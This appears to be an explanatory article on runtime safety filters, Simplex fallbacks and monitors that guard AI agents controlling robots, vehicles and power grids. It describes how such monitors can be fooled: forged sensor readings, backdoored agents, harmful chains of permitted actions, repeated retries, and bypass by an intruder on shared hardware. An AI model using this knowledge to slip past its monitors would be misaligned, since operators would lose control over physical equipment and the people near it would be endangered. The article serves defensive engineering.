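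On the warehouse vehicle, the agent might propose a speed of 2 metres per second. The monitor takes the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser scanner and the current speed from the wheels. It calculates whether the vehicle could still brake in time after following the proposal for one more step, say a tenth of a second. If so, the monitor passes the proposal to the motors; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over and brakes. The monitor has to check one step ahead because a fallback that takes over too late can't prevent the collision.

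The fallback doesn't need the agent's abilities. A short braking program can't find pallet 14, but engineers can test it thoroughly and sometimes prove how it will behave, which they can't do for a network with billions of parameters. The monitor doesn't need access to the agent's internals either, so the approach suits owners who buy their model from a supplier. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial language-model advice, cites Black-Box Simplex, a version of the approach for controllers whose internals are unavailable.

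### The stopping-distance rule

A safety filter can also adjust the agent's action instead of handing control to another program. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures the safety margin in state x. The margin is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. In a simple form, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's proposal.

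For the warehouse vehicle, a natural margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to a stationary obstacle, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. If u is the acceleration that the agent proposes, the margin changes at a rate of −v − vu/a. The filter's condition then becomes a limit on acceleration:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

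The following calculation of the limit uses v = 2 metres per second, a = 1 metre per second squared and γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 6 m | Acceleration of up to 2 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 m | The current speed, but no acceleration |
| 3 m | 1 m | Only braking of at least 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | Only full braking, 1 m/s² |

If a corrupted agent requests constant speed at 3 metres, the filter replaces the request with braking at 0.5 metres per second squared. A larger γ would let the vehicle brake later and harder; with γ = 2, for example, it could still hold its speed at 3 metres.

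The formula holds only if the brakes act immediately and the obstacle stays where it is. If the brakes respond after half a second and a person walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 3 metres in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop, and the person covers 3.75 metres. The vehicle therefore has to begin an emergency stop when the person is 6.75 metres away instead of 2. A wet floor or a heavy pallet would increase the distance further.

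In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter of this type, called AEGIS, to a vision-language-action model without retraining it. They tested it in 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects near the robot arm's target or in the arm's path. They report that the filter improved the obstacle avoidance rate by more than 50% and the task completion rate by nearly 10%. The obstacles were meant to test for accidental collisions, so the results don't show how the filter performs against an attacker.

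### When the filter's own readings are wrong

AEGIS's guarantee depends on accurate perception. A vision-language model first names the single object most likely to be in the way, and other software locates it and encloses it in a simple shape. If an attacker's sign or patch made the model name the wrong object, the filter would keep the arm away from that object and might let it hit another. The proof covers only the gripper assembly at the end of the arm, so the elbow could still hit something.

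False distances cause the same problem on the warehouse vehicle. Suppose a person is standing 2 metres ahead and forged readings add 2 metres to that distance. The filter calculates with 4 metres and lets the vehicle hold its speed when it should already be braking fully. If the agent keeps requesting full speed, the filter later slows the vehicle, but the vehicle still hits the person at about 1.6 metres per second.

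*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) reports preliminary simulations in which noisy distance readings made robots using one filtering method collide far more often. Late readings also made the robots less safe and less accurate, but the differences between methods were smaller than with noisy readings.

One remedy is to build uncertainty into the filter. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) assumes that an attacker can change every pixel of the camera image by up to a set amount. Its filter calculates every position the true image could indicate, then chooses a command that suits the worst of them. In a simulation, an attack steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but the aircraft stayed on with GUARDIAN. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for the aircraft's controls, which updated every 0.1 seconds.

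However, the aircraft problem was small, with images of 8 by 16 pixels and a state of three numbers. GUARDIAN uses a table of safe states that the designer must calculate in advance, and the table grows exponentially with the size of the state. At 100 values per number, the table for the aircraft has a million entries, while one for a robot arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds would have 10²⁸. The guarantee also holds only if the image changes by no more than an assumed amount, and a printed patch changes its part of the image by far more.

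A simpler approach is to give the filter a separate sensor of a different kind from the agent's, such as a laser scanner if the agent relies on a camera. The fallback also needs reliable information. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex design for a driving model in which the fallback is a program in the CARLA simulator that receives a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users. A real car has no such source, so a fallback that works in simulation may be much less dependable on a road.

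### Harm made of permitted movements

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's filter has its own laser scanner and limits only forward motion. The table shows what the filter would do during several of the attacks on this vehicle.

| Attack | Does the filter prevent the harm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patch hides a person from the agent's camera | Yes | The laser scanner still detects the person |
| A backdoor makes the agent drive at a rack | Yes | The command breaks the stopping-distance limit |
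| A harmful gain makes the vehicle swerve | Not by itself | The filter doesn't check sideways motion |
| Forged laser pulses hide a person from the scanner | No | The filter calculates with a false distance |
| Forged laser pulses create an obstacle | No | The filter itself stops the vehicle |
| A sign redirects the vehicle to bay 7 | No | Every movement on the way is allowed |
| An intruder takes over the agent's computer | Only if the filter runs on separate hardware | Otherwise the intruder can switch it off |

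*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) measured how much a collision monitor misses when the task itself is wrong. In simulation, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a budget. Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands that skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted area or wasted the budget. Over 108 runs per method, a Simplex collision monitor detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as with no monitor.

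Their own monitor predicts where a command will lead and rejects it if the car could no longer complete its mission. It raised the success rate to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule, detected 41% of the faults but didn't improve the success rate because it usually reacted too late. The faults were random, not chosen by an attacker, and even the best monitor missed about 41% of them.

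To check a task, a monitor needs a statement of what the task is. The warehouse vehicle can compare each planned destination with the operator's stored order, but broader rules are harder to write down. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes pairing a fast filter such as AEGIS, which corrects each movement, with a slower program called RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate written safety rules into formal logic. The language model can mistranslate a rule, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the model. *GARV* (2026) starts from a map and a set of rules that are already formal. It checks every route that a robot could take to carry out a plan, and returns either a route that breaks a rule or a certificate, which is reliable only if the map is accurate.

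A combination of permitted tasks can also cause a collision. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, considered a humanoid robot that takes requests from several people, such as patients in a hospital. An attacker makes an ordinary request while the robot is busy with someone else's task. Each task is safe on its own, but the extra one leaves the robot in a position or moving at a speed from which its safety filter can't prevent a collision when the robot returns to the original task. Bao and colleagues found such cases for all seven filters they tested in simulation, and reproduced one case per filter on a real Unitree G1.

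The filters failed because they considered only the current step. In one case, the filter reacted to the obstacle, but its setting for how fast the arm must move away was too low for the arm's speed. A higher setting prevented the collision, but above a certain value the filter failed again because no movement the arm could make met the requirement. The range of settings that worked was narrow and differed between tasks and obstacles.

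The attacker in these tests knew the filter and all its settings, and nobody knows how common vulnerable situations are. The researchers' figures for the simulated cases suggest that the robot passed within 3 millimetres of the obstacle even without the attack, so a larger safety margin might have prevented some of the collisions. But in scenarios already known to be vulnerable, 35% of randomly chosen extra tasks caused a failure, so such failures could also happen by accident. Bao and colleagues suggest that robots should not accept new tasks during scheduled ones. A complete solution would need filters that predict whether a safe movement will still exist later, which remains an open research problem.

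### Retries, bypasses and situations that look the same

Owners replace AI models often, so they would like a safety guarantee that survives a change of agent. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is possible. They show that testing proposals one at a time is not enough. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of harmful proposals and the agent tries again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one harmful proposal is

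1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

after k attempts, or 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The agent need not be hostile, because many planners routinely propose several actions and use the first that passes.

The monitor should instead calculate the whole set of allowed actions in advance, and its designers should limit the chance that this set contains anything harmful. The stopping-distance filter already works like this. It sets one limit on acceleration, which the agent can't change by asking again.

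The small risks from each check still add up. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. To guarantee a total risk below one in a thousand by adding up the risks of all the checks, the designers would have to keep the risk of each check below about 3.5 in a billion.

The guarantee also requires that every command from the agent to the motors pass through the monitor. If the agent and the monitor share a computer, an intruder with root access could bypass the monitor or rewrite it, so the monitor should run on separate hardware between the agent and the motors.

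Even a perfect monitor can't distinguish situations that produce the same readings. If ᾱ is the risk of allowing a harmful action in one situation, 1 − β is the chance of allowing a useful action in the other, and δ measures how different the readings are, from 0 to 1, then

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose an attack makes an occupied aisle look exactly like an empty one, so that δ = 0. A monitor that lets the vehicle proceed in 90% of empty aisles (β = 0.1) will then also let it proceed in at least 90% of the occupied ones. A better algorithm can't change this, but another sensor might, because it could make the readings differ.

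### Time and false alarms

A check helps only if it finishes before the action it is meant to stop. GUARDIAN takes 0.03 seconds, which is fast enough for a taxiing aircraft but would be about eight times too slow for a protection relay with a 4-millisecond cycle. The test for faked recordings takes 15 to 20 seconds. Tsai and Hariri's mission check took 0.08 milliseconds per step, so checking the task can be fast if the rules are simple.

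Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 864,000 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would stop the system needlessly about 86 times a day. Staff would soon want to switch it off, as many pilots did with false collision warnings in a flight simulator. To cause no more than one false stop a month, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 26 million checks.

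*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) proposes that a car should brake hard only if an obstacle persists for a short time. Requiring three alarms in a row from the warehouse vehicle's monitor would almost eliminate false stops if false alarms were independent. The benefit would be smaller in practice because false alarms often come in clusters, as glare or dust lasts for many frames. The rule also delays braking for a real person by 0.2 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 40 centimetres. The paper also suggests slowing down when perception becomes unstable, which is less disruptive than a full stop if the alarm is false and shortens the braking distance if it is real.

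Hatami and colleagues recommend graded responses for the same reason. After a weak warning, the system might only alert an operator. After a stronger one, it might remove the agent's permission to use certain tools, and after the strongest, it might disconnect the agent from the machinery. They argue that a detector of fake data should not control a safety-critical system alone. Other evidence, such as the data's origin or a physical measurement, should support the detector's result before anything moves.

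### A smart-grid case study

ANCHOR-Grid protects the digital twin of a power grid, a software copy that operators use for monitoring and simulation. An attacker who feeds the twin believable false data could lead operators to make bad decisions. ANCHOR-Grid compares the data with small, unpredictable changes in the frequency of the mains supply. The grid itself produces these changes, so an attacker could not forge them at will without controlling a large part of it.

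| Condition | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Occasional attacks with fake data | 99.8% detected, 0.2% false alarms |
| Frequent attacks with fake data | 97.5% detected, 1.5% false alarms |
| Replay of data 5 seconds old | 94% detected |
| Replay of data 120 seconds old | 98.5% detected |
| 5% added noise | 96.5% detected |
| 20% added noise | 88% detected |
| Network delay from under 5 to 200 milliseconds | Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 95% |

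Recent replays are probably harder to detect because the frequency has had less time to change. The method needs only light signal processing, but it takes seconds to produce a result. Hatami and colleagues therefore present it as a check on the twin's data, not as a replacement for protection relays.

The study describes its false-alarm rates as acceptable, but that depends on how often the check runs and what an alarm does. At one check per second, a rate of 0.2% would produce about 173 false alarms a day, and 1.5% would produce almost 1,300. An operator could not investigate that many, and an automatic shutdown at each would be far worse than most attacks. The rates would be more tolerable if software combined many checks before raising an alarm. The study also included no language-model agents, so using the check to protect them is still a proposal.

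### Privileges, signatures and interlocks

Limited privileges prevent a corrupted agent from doing things its job never requires. The warehouse agent needs to choose routes and speeds, but it doesn't need to change the filter's braking limit, silence the obstacle alarm or install software. Hatami and colleagues describe a program called AgentBound that intercepts an agent's tool calls and enforces such limits. They also describe a "dual LLM" design, which separates an untrusted planning agent from a second agent that has permission to act. The separation helps only if the second agent rejects requests outside a fixed policy. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the planner can act through the second agent.

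Signed commands stop an outsider on the network, but Eslami and Yu point out that they don't stop a corrupted agent. Provenance records show where a piece of data came from and who has changed it, so the vehicle could reject a new destination that came from a retrieved document. According to Hatami and colleagues, checking the signed origin of an image takes little computing. Records on a blockchain are too slow for real-time filtering, but they can help investigators afterwards.

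A hard-wired interlock prevents a dangerous state through an electrical or mechanical connection that doesn't depend on the agent's software. For example, a bumper on the warehouse vehicle could open a switch that cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, and a message from the agent can't close that switch. Interlocks are crude, since a bumper acts only after contact, but they still work when an attacker controls every computer on the vehicle.

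Programmable safety equipment doesn't offer the same assurance. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which were designed to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The plant shut down when some of the controllers detected a fault, and investigators then discovered the malware.

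Stopping isn't always safe either. Bao and colleagues note that a conventional emergency stop can make a humanoid robot fall over, and that moving it to a fixed recovery position can cause another collision. They call for a stop that adapts to the robot's current posture. A chemical plant may need cooling long after production ends, and operators can't simply switch off a power grid. In such systems the fallback has to keep part of the process running, often under older automation or by hand, as in Ukraine after the 2015 attack.

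### What official guidance advises and what the law requires

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart were the guidance's main authors. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber security agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were co-authors.

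The guidance advises operators to make sure that any process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for when this happens, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

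CISA also advises having equipment send data out to an AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. Operators should ask suppliers which products contain AI and whether it can be switched off. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

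The guidance recommends human involvement but acknowledges that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. To address this, it recommends adding points at which a safety threshold, another sensor or a change of state brings in a person. In fast processes, automatic protection still has to respond first.

The document is entirely voluntary and states that it doesn't override existing legal obligations. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that safety standards for industrial and service robots call for run-time monitoring, emergency stops and human override. These standards are also usually voluntary, but laws, contracts and insurers often rely on them.

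Binding rules are found mainly in laws on product safety and critical infrastructure. EU law already requires an emergency stop on most machinery. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, adds that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and Hatami and colleagues class it as soft law.
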